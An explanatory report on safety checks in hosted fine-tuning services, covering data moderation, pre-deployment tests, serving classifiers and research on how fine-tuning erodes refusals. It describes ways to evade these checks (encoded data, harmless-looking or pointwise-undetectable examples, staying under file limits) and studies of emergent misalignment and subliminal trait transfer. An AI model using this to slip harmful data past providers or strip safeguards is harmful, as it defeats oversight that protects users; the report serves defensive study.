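# Safeguards for hosted fine-tuning services

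## What is a hosted fine-tuning service, and where can it check for harm?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that its developer sets by training it on a great deal of text. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to make it better at one job or to give its answers a particular form. Some companies sell hosted fine-tuning services, in which the customer uploads the examples, the provider trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the result over the internet. The provider's model is called the base model before this training and the tuned model after it.

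Providers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Fine-tuning on a customer's examples changes the same weights that hold the effects of this safety training. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ten examples can be enough to undo much of it, although Microsoft tells customers that ten are too few to change a model's answers noticeably. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that purely harmless samples can also weaken safety training, so customers can do this damage without intending to.

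### What the training changes

Instead of fine-tuning a model's weights, a firm can steer the model by putting instructions and sample answers in every request. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, a guide for developers, recommends trying an existing model first and training only if it falls short. Fine-tuning is worthwhile when the instructions have grown long and the answers still vary too much.

The training program shows the model a prompt from the customer's file, computes how probable the model finds the reply supplied with it, and adjusts the weights to make that reply slightly more probable. It then repeats this with the next example. Ordinary fine-tuning measures only how well the model matches the examples, so it does not reward the model for keeping earlier behavior such as refusing harmful requests.

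Services offer three main forms of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains on prompts paired with the answers the customer wants. Preference fine-tuning trains on prompts with two answers each, making the answer people preferred more likely and the other less likely. Reinforcement fine-tuning has the model write its own answers, scores them by a rule the customer chooses, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. On Google Cloud, for example, the rule can be the customer's own program. Reinforcement fine-tuning leaves less for a safety check to examine, because the customer's file can contain only prompts, without the answers the model will learn from.

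Customers also choose a few settings, or accept the defaults. An epoch is one full pass through the training file. The batch size is the number of examples the program processes before each update of the weights, and the learning rate sets how large each update is. At Microsoft the default batch size depends on the base model, but the customer can instead have the service calculate it as 0.2% of the number of examples in the file. A file of 500 examples gives a batch size of one, so the program updates the weights 500 times per epoch and 1,500 times over three epochs.

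Many services train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the base model's weights unchanged. They often use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and combine the adapter with the base model when the customer uses it. This saves much computing, since the provider can keep one base model and many small adapters. It does not by itself protect the safety training, because the customer uses the combined model, and the adapter can change how that model behaves.

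### Who offers it, and what the customer gets back

In December 2026 several large firms offer fine-tuning of closed models, whose weights are not published. Google Cloud tunes its Gemini models, and Microsoft tunes OpenAI's models on a platform called Foundry. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tunes Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. OpenAI is closing its own service in stages, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Thinking Machines Lab, whose service is called Tinker, specialise in open-weight models, which anyone can download. The big clouds tune these models too. AWS added OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the Chinese Qwen models to those it tunes, according to its *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026).

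The customer of a typical service supplies a file of examples, the name of a base model, a training method and perhaps some settings. The service returns the name of the tuned model. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer puts this name into a request where a base model's name would go. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the job returns the names of a model and an endpoint, the address to which the customer's software sends its questions. The provider usually keeps the weights. For one class of hosted models, Microsoft states that the customer cannot download the tuned model but has exclusive use of it and can delete it at any time.

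With Tinker, the customer writes the training program. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions the program uses to control the company's machines. The provider receives examples as the program sends them, so it may never have a finished file to approve or reject.

### One job and its six points of control

Suppose a kitchen appliance retailer wants an assistant for its support desk. It has 500 customer questions, each paired with a past reply from its best staff, and it orders supervised fine-tuning of a closed model on them. The provider can act at six points: the account, the upload, training, testing before deployment, serving the model, and enforcement afterwards.

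**Account.** The retailer first needs permission to use the service. On Microsoft's platform, that means a subscription to the company's Azure cloud, a project and a user role that allows fine-tuning. The provider can know who is paying, what the customer says it will do and how the account has been used before, but it knows nothing yet about the job. It can turn the customer away, ask for more information, or open some features only to customers it has approved. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) describes a restriction of this last kind, under which organisations with an approved business use can adjust several content filters, while the controls against harm to children stay fixed for everyone.

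**Upload.** Next the retailer sends its file, one example per line. OpenAI and Microsoft accept as few as ten examples, while Google advises at least 100 to 500. The provider can read every question and answer the model will learn from, and refusing a bad file now saves the cost of training. After checking the format, the provider can run data moderation, which looks for forbidden content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for models of the GPT-4o generation, describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds content above a set severity, the job fails, the customer learns which categories caused the failure, and Microsoft charges nothing.

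The retailer's file might contain an angry customer's threat to smash a dishwasher over someone's head, and a crude check could flag it. Providers worry more about the opposite error, approving a harmful file. Reading the examples shows what each one contains, but not how training on 500 of them together will change the weights.

During training, the provider's computers perform every update, so in principle the provider can inspect the whole process. It normally watches the loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions get closer to the examples. The loss measures fit and carries little information about safety, since 500 polite replies and 500 sets of criminal instructions can both produce a smoothly falling curve. The provider can also restrict the training settings or mix examples of proper refusals into the customer's data, which is one of the defences that *Towards Safeguarding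 LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) lists.

OpenAI and Microsoft save a checkpoint, a working copy of the model, at the end of each epoch and let the customer use the last three. A provider that tested only the final copy would leave the other two untested. Customers can also start a new job from a model they have already tuned, so the provider needs the model's history as well as the latest file to know what it was trained on.

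**Pre-deployment test.** Once training ends, the provider can question the tuned model before the retailer may use it. OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If the model misses the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model, using the same approach as for its base models, and records only whether the customer may deploy it. This is the first point at which the provider examines the model's behaviour. But the provider sees only the answers to its own questions, so a model can pass and still misbehave on other questions.

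**Serving.** The retailer connects the model to its website, and shoppers start asking it questions. Every question and answer passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can see for the first time how the model is actually used. It can check both questions and answers with a serving-time classifier, a separate program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. Microsoft's default filters block a request and return an error when a question or answer exceeds the severity threshold for a category.

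A provider can check for harm with a separate model that the customer has never trained. Using the tuned model as its own monitor is riskier, because the customer's data may have impaired its judgement. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* draws this distinction and also tests a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) instead of the text itself. The provider can run a probe because it holds the model, but someone who only sends requests from outside cannot.

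**Enforcement.** By now the provider may have a record of failed uploads, failed tests and blocked requests, all tied to one account. Any one of these could be an accident, but several together are more suspicious. The provider can warn the customer, withdraw the tuned model or close the account. Withdrawal works because the model runs only on the provider's computers. OpenAI used the same control for an ordinary purpose when it set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Some hosts of open-weight models let customers download their tuned models, and a provider cannot recall a downloaded copy.

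### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check can miss harm or flag something harmless. Its detection rate, which research papers often call the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Suppose that 1,000 customers submit fine-tuning jobs in a month, and that 20 of the jobs are harmful. The provider's check gives each job a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold flags more jobs of both kinds:

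| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs flagged, of 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Harmless jobs flagged, of 980 | 49 | 196 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Harmful share of all flagged jobs | 27% | 9% |

Lowering the threshold to catch one more harmful job adds 147 false alarms. Even at the higher threshold, nearly three in four flagged customers have done nothing wrong, because harmless jobs are so much more common than harmful ones. A provider therefore learns very little from a detection rate alone, since a check that flagged every job would detect 100% of the harmful ones.

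A real provider does not know which 20 jobs are harmful. Researchers estimate the rates on cases they already know to be harmful or harmless, so a check with a 90% detection rate on those cases may do far worse against a kind of harmful data they don't include. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* partly addresses this problem by keeping some kinds of attack out of the data used to build its monitors, then testing the monitors on them.

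A check's false positive rate also depends on whether it judges single examples or whole files. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples would flag about five of the 500 in the retailer's file. If the provider rejected any file with even one flagged example, and the mistakes were independent, it would reject more than 99% of harmless files of that size. Providers instead reject files in which the flagged share is too large. This lets the retailer's file through, but it also lets through a few truly bad examples, since ten of them would make up only 2% of the file. Ten bad examples among 490 good ones may well do less damage than ten alone, but a provider can't count on that.

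## How do providers moderate uploaded training data?

Providers run a classifier over each of the hundreds or thousands of examples in an uploaded file, then apply a rule to the results to decide whether to train on the file or refuse it. They publish a fair amount about their classifiers but very little about these rules, so customers mostly learn the rules by having a file rejected.

### How a classifier scores one example

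OpenAI offers developers a free moderation classifier for screening text and images in their own products. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the classifier returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories of harmful content, plus one overall flag.

For the message in which an angry customer of the appliance retailer threatens to smash a dishwasher over someone's head, the classifier might give scores of 0.7 for threatening harassment, 0.6 for violence and close to zero for everything else (these numbers are invented). With a cut-off of 0.5, the flags for threatening harassment and violence would switch on, and so would the overall flag.

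Moderation results depend heavily on how the provider defines each category. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice or instructions for illicit acts, so the test is what a reader could do with the text. The "violence" category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, so it can include a crime novel or an accident report that doesn't encourage anyone to act. The hate category covers only content that targets a protected group, such as people of a particular religion or nationality. Hateful abuse of an unprotected group, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment.

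Scoring training examples is complicated because each one pairs a question with an answer, often preceded by a system prompt. Suppose a customer's file includes a request for help making a weapon, followed by a refusal. The request looks harmful on its own, but training on the pair would strengthen the model's refusals. Scoring only the questions would therefore discard some of the safest data, while scoring only the answers would miss short replies that are harmful only in context.

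Images are harder to moderate than text. OpenAI's classifier scores them in only six of its 13 categories: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. It applies the illicit categories only to text, so a photographed page of criminal instructions would get no score in those categories.

### How much harm the classifier misses

OpenAI reports the classifier's accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, and recall is the detection rate. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the area summarises this trade-off across all cut-offs. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of harmful examples in the test set.

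On text, the classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence. It did worse on the categories closest to what safety training teaches a model to refuse: 0.747 for illicit advice, 0.725 for illicit advice involving violence or weapons, and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The lowest score was 0.637, for threatening harassment. OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024 on public data that included tweets, forum posts and comments, which don't look much like a training file of questions and answers. A provider also can't get a detection rate from these scores, because that rate depends on the cut-off it picks.

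Classifiers can also learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. OpenAI countered this with artificial sentences that apply the same insult to a group of people or to an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 of them raised the average score of an earlier version of its classifier on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, a large gain, but the classifier was still weak.

In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation systems on material much closer to a harmful training file. They drew 1,500 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research, and tried to filter out the harmful questions with each system. OpenAI's public moderation tool caught 602 (40%), ShieldGemma caught 771 (51%), Llama Guard 2 caught 860 (57%) and WildGuard caught 1,075 (72%). OpenAI's GPT-4o,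 a general-purpose model rather than a dedicated classifier, caught the most, at 1,108 (74%).

The researchers then tested whether the 392 harmful pairs that GPT-4o had missed mattered. They fine-tuned five open-weight models, with 2 to 13 billion weights each, on five ordinary tasks such as writing database queries and summarising chats. They repeated each of the 25 combinations of model and task with different amounts of harmful data mixed in. Afterwards they asked every tuned model 700 harmful questions. Averaged over the 25 combinations, 5% of answers were harmful after training on clean data, 31% when only the 392 missed pairs were mixed in, and 57% when all 1,500 harmful pairs were.

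Filtering cut the damage by about half, but results varied widely from model to model. With the 392 pairs in the data, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to only 4% of the questions after training on chat summaries, while Mistral 7B reached 51% after training on database queries, up from 14% with clean data. These are small, fairly old models, and the larger closed models that customers tune on hosted services may hold up better or worse.

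### What providers tell their customers

When OpenAI rejects a training file, it sends a short explanation, which a customer posted in the developer-forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. The explanation is that the file either contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create model outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples, but its guide to supervised fine-tuning gives no number. The guide covers the tests of the finished model in detail but sets out no rule for the training file. The clause about outputs seems to concern the purpose of the data. Checking the purpose could in principle catch a file whose examples all pass individually, but the guide does not describe how OpenAI would judge purpose.

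When moderating images, OpenAI has skipped some examples and blocked the whole file only for outright violations, according to a reply apparently written by OpenAI staff in the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*. The policy on pictures of people also covered cartoons of them. Developers could learn why the service skipped images, but not exactly which ones.

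Microsoft is more explicit, at least for the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models its guide covers. It names the four kinds of harm it checks for and fails jobs at a fixed severity level. Customers cannot change that level, and content filters they have configured for other purposes do not affect it. Microsoft does not state what the level is or whether one example above it is enough to fail a job.

Customers' error messages provide a few more details. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support site, reproduces a message that reported 70 violent items in a validation file, which contains the examples a customer holds back from training to measure progress. Microsoft therefore checks validation files as well as training files, and its system keeps a count for each type of harm. OpenAI appears to check validation files too, since a customer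 reported in the forum thread *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* that OpenAI sometimes rejected the validation file instead of the training file.

Amazon's documentation differs by model. For Claude, AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that customers get when automated tests find material in a job that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS advises the customer to remove anything inconsistent with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error persists. The documentation gives no categories, scores or limits.

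AWS's *Responsible use* lists the types of content that guide the design of Amazon's own Nova models, from animal abuse to malware, but does not mention screening customers' training files. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* covers access, permissions and file formats, and does not mention a content check either. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves a general right to detect violations automatically across the platform, which could include training data. AWS also offers approved Nova customers adjustable filters for processing and generating sensitive material, but its announcement does not mention training files.

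Google's guides to tuning Gemini describe no moderation of training data. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* covers formatting and quality, and advises customers to make their examples resemble the requests they expect the tuned model to receive. Google Cloud's instructions for running a tuning job include no content check between upload and the finished model. Google runs automated classifiers across its generative AI services to detect abuse, but the follow-up process that Google Cloud describes concerns customers' prompts.

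Google and Amazon may check the data customers upload to fine-tune Gemini and Nova in ways they don't describe, partly because a published limit would show an abuser how much harmful data to include. Whether or not they do, customers have little information for predicting whether their file will pass, and outsiders have little for judging the safeguard.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, even a thorough check of the training file could miss a harmful preference in the scoring rules. Google Cloud allows up to 16 rules per job, and one kind sends each of the model's answers to a program the customer hosts. To find such a preference, a provider would have to moderate the scoring rules or the answers that score well.

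### Setting a limit for the whole file

OpenAI's phrase "too many" makes sense because rejecting any file with a flagged example would block nearly every clean file, as the retailer's 500 examples showed. Even if the false positive rate were halved to 0.5%, a clean file of 1,000 examples would get five false flags on average, and 99.3% of such files would get at least one.

A provider therefore has to allow some flags and choose how many. The table assumes that the provider rejects a file of 1,000 examples when the number of flags exceeds the limit, and that the classifier's mistakes are independent. The last two columns give the number of harmful examples at which true and false flags together reach the limit on average, using the detection rates that Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o (74%) and OpenAI's public moderation tool (40%). Files with fewer harmful examples will usually pass.

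| Flags allowed | Clean files wrongly rejected | Harmful examples at the limit, 74% detection | Harmful examples at the limit, 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | about 1 in 75 | 7 | 13 |
| 15 (1.5%) | about 1 in 15,000 | 14 | 25 |
| 20 (2%) | fewer than 1 in 10 million | 20 | 38 |

A perfect classifier with a 2% limit would let 20 harmful examples through. The 74% classifier lets through about as many, because its false flags use up part of the allowance and roughly offset the harmful examples it misses. The 40% classifier lets through nearly twice as many. Tightening the limit from 2% to 1% cuts these numbers by about two thirds but rejects one honest customer in 75. A provider might well accept that if the customer can appeal.

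A percentage limit allows more harmful examples as the file grows. The database task that Yang and colleagues used has 77,577 training examples. The 1,500 harmful pairs made up 1.9% of the combined file, so a 2% limit would have let them all through even if a classifier had flagged every one. After training on that file, Gemma 2B gave harmful answers to 62% of the test questions, compared with 4.5% after training on the clean version.

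A provider could instead compare the number of flags with the number it would expect from a clean file. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the clean database file should produce about 388 flags, give or take about 20. The 1,500 harmful pairs would add about 600 even at the 40% detection rate, far more than chance could explain. This works only if the provider knows the false positive rate for that kind of data, which depends heavily on the subject. Database queries should raise almost no false flags, while film scripts or court records might raise them on one line in ten. The provider can't tell from the count alone whether a high number of flags comes from the subject matter or from a customer uploading harmful data.

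Counting flagged examples does not catch pointwise-undetectable data, in which no single example looks harmful, or harmful text that the customer has encoded. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used eight kinds of attack to train models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight got past its existing safeguards. One of the training files was 99% ordinary data.

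### Files rejected by mistake

No provider publishes how many harmless files it rejects. The available evidence is scattered complaints on support forums. These can't establish a rate, because people whose files pass have no reason to post and nobody else can inspect the data that complainants describe as clean. They do show which kinds of work run into problems.

Several reported rejections involve political text. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a researcher describes trying to fine-tune GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, using examples that contained some crude language. OpenAI rejected the file, although the researcher had previously run the same task on GPT-3.5. A second attempt with a public benchmark of political tweets also failed. OpenAI's support team suggested removing the offending examples and checking the rest with the public moderation tool,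 but the researcher needed the full dataset to keep the results comparable. Another customer in the thread reported the same problem with election campaign emails.

The advice to use the public tool also worked badly for other people. One customer removed the 17 of 900 examples that the tool flagged, but the file was still rejected. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer got the same result after running every example through the tool, which flagged hardly any. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer described a file that OpenAI accepted for GPT-3.5 but rejected for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, even though no example had scored above 0.001 on the public tool. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a user cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before it passed, removing some lines by hand because they mentioned politics.

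The most likely explanation is that OpenAI checks training files with something other than its public tool, or with different cut-offs. Its tests of finished models use 13 categories that overlap with the public tool's 13 but include "propaganda", which OpenAI defines as praise or assistance for an ideology that violates its policies. The public tool has no such category. If OpenAI applies similar categories to training files, a customer's political data could pass every public check and still be rejected. This is a guess that OpenAI has not confirmed, and it wouldn't explain the rejection of data that had nothing to do with politics.

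Cohen (2024) describes a similar mismatch at Microsoft in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. Cohen cleaned a set of conversations, which included passages from films and television, with OpenAI's moderation tool, but Microsoft's check rejected the file for violence. Cohen complained that Microsoft's site did not show which rows had caused the failure, so there was no way to tell how much of the file to fix.

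Identifying the flagged rows would help honest customers, but it would also help anyone trying to adjust a harmful file until it passed. Practice varies, even within one company. The error that Ayala received four months later had a space for line numbers, but it was empty in the copy Ayala posted.

Customers who need harmful text in order to detect it have the strongest complaint about moderation of training data. In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic reports that it tuned the model to moderate comments on internet forums, including insults, threats and explicit content, and raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. A training file for that job will normally contain many insults and threats. A classifier that scores each comment for harassment will correctly flag them, and a provider that limits the share of flagged examples will then reject the file, even though the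 customer is building a safeguard.

Ayala's organisation was building a classifier on Microsoft's platform, and the check on training data flagged examples that were essential to it. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, so Ayala asked whether that approval could extend to the training data check. Microsoft's published rules did not allow this, because the check's thresholds are the same for every customer. A provider could vary the thresholds and let a vetted moderation company upload data it would refuse from other customers, but the safeguard would then depend on how well the provider vets its customers.

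## Why can harmless-looking training data make a model unsafe?

Data moderation scores training examples one at a time, but the model learns from all of them together. Suppose each of the appliance retailer's 500 replies advises a shopper to replace a broken machine instead of repairing it. Any one reply may be sound advice, and a reviewer who read only that reply would approve it. Together, the replies teach the model to tell every shopper to buy a new machine. Training data can make a model unsafe in the same way, by teaching it something that no single example contains.

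Researchers have found that several kinds of harmless-looking data can make a model unsafe. Ordinary data can weaken refusals by accident, and data with flaws in one narrow area can affect the model's behavior in others. Data written by another model can pass on that model's hidden traits. Someone can also deliberately design harmful data to pass every check.

### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

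Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat. To measure the damage to safety, they collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies forbid. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it got a 5.

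The researchers first tested openly harmful data. Training on ten harmful question-and-answer pairs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 50%. As far as they could tell, OpenAI's check on training data did not flag the pairs. They also ran 100 such pairs through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17 of the questions and 21 of the answers. GPT-4 gave all 100 pairs the worst score, so a better filter could have caught this data.

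A better filter would not have helped in the next experiment. The researchers tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a similar collection about images. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after one pass through the data.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
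| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

A model's starting figures differ between datasets because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers also used in the test. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with 105 of the 330 harmful instructions, up from 18. In both models and with every dataset, refusals fell most on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning.

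Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that the data may conflict with it, because safety training teaches a model to withhold help sometimes and Alpaca contains thousands of examples of giving it. Adding examples of proper refusals to Alpaca helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 such examples and to 22.1% with 1,000.

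A later analysis led by Qi, summarised by Li and colleagues, may explain why so little fine-tuning can make a model unsafe. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, making the model likely to start with a refusal. Further into an answer, a model with safety training is about as likely to produce harmful text as one without it. Fine-tuning that changes how answers begin can therefore undo much of the protection.

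*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists several competing explanations from earlier work: a few unusual examples may conflict with the safety training, the training settings may be too aggressive, or the model may sit at a point where small changes to its weights have large effects on safety. The paper itself proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that routes harmful requests to a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a result that fits this proposal. After harmless fine-tuning, models that process sound could still detect harmful requests but refused them less reliably.

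Evidence on newer models is mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B lost a substantial part of their safety after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though less than after training on harmful data. Li and colleagues found no such loss when they trained adapters on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Llama 3.2 3B refused 82% of harmful requests before training and 95% after, and Qwen3 4B went from 100% to 99%. Their warning that harmless samples can compromise safety comes from a different test, which used data prepared for the purpose.

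The 2026 studies used different models, data and ways of measuring safety, so nobody can say which difference matters most. The four models are also much smaller than the closed models many customers tune. The 2023 figures show that harmless data can make a model unsafe, but they are a poor guide to how much damage a customer should expect today.

### Narrow flaws that spread

A model with weakened refusals still gives harmful answers only when someone asks for them. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a different kind of training can make a model give malicious answers to innocent questions, which they called emergent misalignment. After they tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes, the model behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code.

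Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested how far it extends. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one type of answer at a time, then asked each copy 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

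Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the eight fields made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish.

Lost refusals can't explain this, because the same thing happened to a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Wang and colleagues propose that the cause is the characters, some of them malicious, that a model learns to imitate from internet text. Making a malicious character more prominent is an easy way for training to make bad advice more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

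The researchers tested this idea with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activations into many separate features. One feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, had become stronger in every misaligned copy. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the tuned copies. In a control from the original experiments, insecure code presented as educational material did not cause broad misalignment, which also supports this idea. The model seems to learn partly from what kind of character would give such answers, and a check of each answer's content would not measure that.

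*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this account. It found that training four open-weight models on bad data strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature in a healthy model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. In a search of a million web documents, the text that most activated these features came from stories about villains and domination.

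*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that models given narrow training normally gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When the researchers blocked one small part of the model's internal activity throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Blocking a random part of the same size left it at 27.5%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment varies across test questions, so a short safety test can miss it by including only questions that the tuned model still answers well.

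Data moderation would struggle to catch a training file in which every example contains bad advice. A classifier for violence, hate and criminal instructions will not flag bad advice about brake pads. The provider would need to check whether the answers are correct, often in a field that the customer knows better than it does.

The share of bad data matters too. Wang and colleagues trained on 6,000 answers at a time, mixing correct and incorrect ones in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, and when 75% of the code answers were insecure. They do not treat these shares as a safe limit. With only 5% bad data, the malicious-character feature was already more active, although the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment.

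In reinforcement fine-tuning, a flawed scoring rule can damage a model in a similar way to flawed answers. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering. They rewarded it for inaccurate answers in four of the fields and found significant misalignment in many of them.

A provider that knows about the damage can easily reverse it. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

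### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An expert can spot bad advice in training data, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. It arises in distillation, a common way to build cheaper models by training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher".

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the original design and repeat part of it. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal. The teacher then produces material on something else, such as sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A student that starts from the same base model trains on what is left, while a control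 student trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that the students acquired their teachers' preferences, and that the method could also transmit misalignment.

In the 2026 repetition, each student trained on 10,000 examples. The largest reported effect involved a preference for a politician. When its teacher preferred Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5 7B named him as its favourite in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Training on the politician data also made Qwen more willing to discuss politicians, although the data never mentioned politics. Qwen declined about 20% to 25% of such questions before training and a smaller share afterwards.

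The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral. It was also weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers. For some animals the effect reversed. Qwen became less likely than the control to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on data from teachers that favoured them.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell one trait-carrying set of number sequences from the control set. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) suggests that a student can learn from a signal this hard to detect because training adds up the small effects of thousands of examples, which lean slightly towards the trait on average even though any single one may lean away from it.

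Suppose, hypothetically, that each training example leans towards a trait by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. The best possible check on a single example would be right about 51% of the time. But the average over 10,000 examples would be five standard errors from zero, which almost never happens by chance. A provider could do this calculation only if it knew which trait to measure.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, remove that requirement by looking for a change in the weights that is the same across several datasets from one teacher. This method suits a company investigating its own models better than a provider that receives a single file from a customer.

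Cleaning the text does not reliably remove the signal either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which hidden traits survived a faithful paraphrase of the data. Using different models as teacher and student reduces transfer more. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reports that transfer is much weaker in that case.

### Data designed to pass every check

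People who want to remove a model's safeguards can look for harmless-seeming data that will do it. Qi and colleagues used ten examples that neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor their GPT-4 judge flagged, and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Li and colleagues tested another method on newer models, also with ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 74% to 6% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 100% to 22% for Qwen3 4B. A provider may still catch such a model in use, because its harmful answers are openly harmful and a serving-time classifier can check them.

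*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks designed to evade pointwise checks, which judge each training example or conversation by itself. The paper calls an attack pointwise undetectable when, for every example in training and in use, the request and answer both comply with the provider's rules and the model was reasonably likely to give that answer before tuning.

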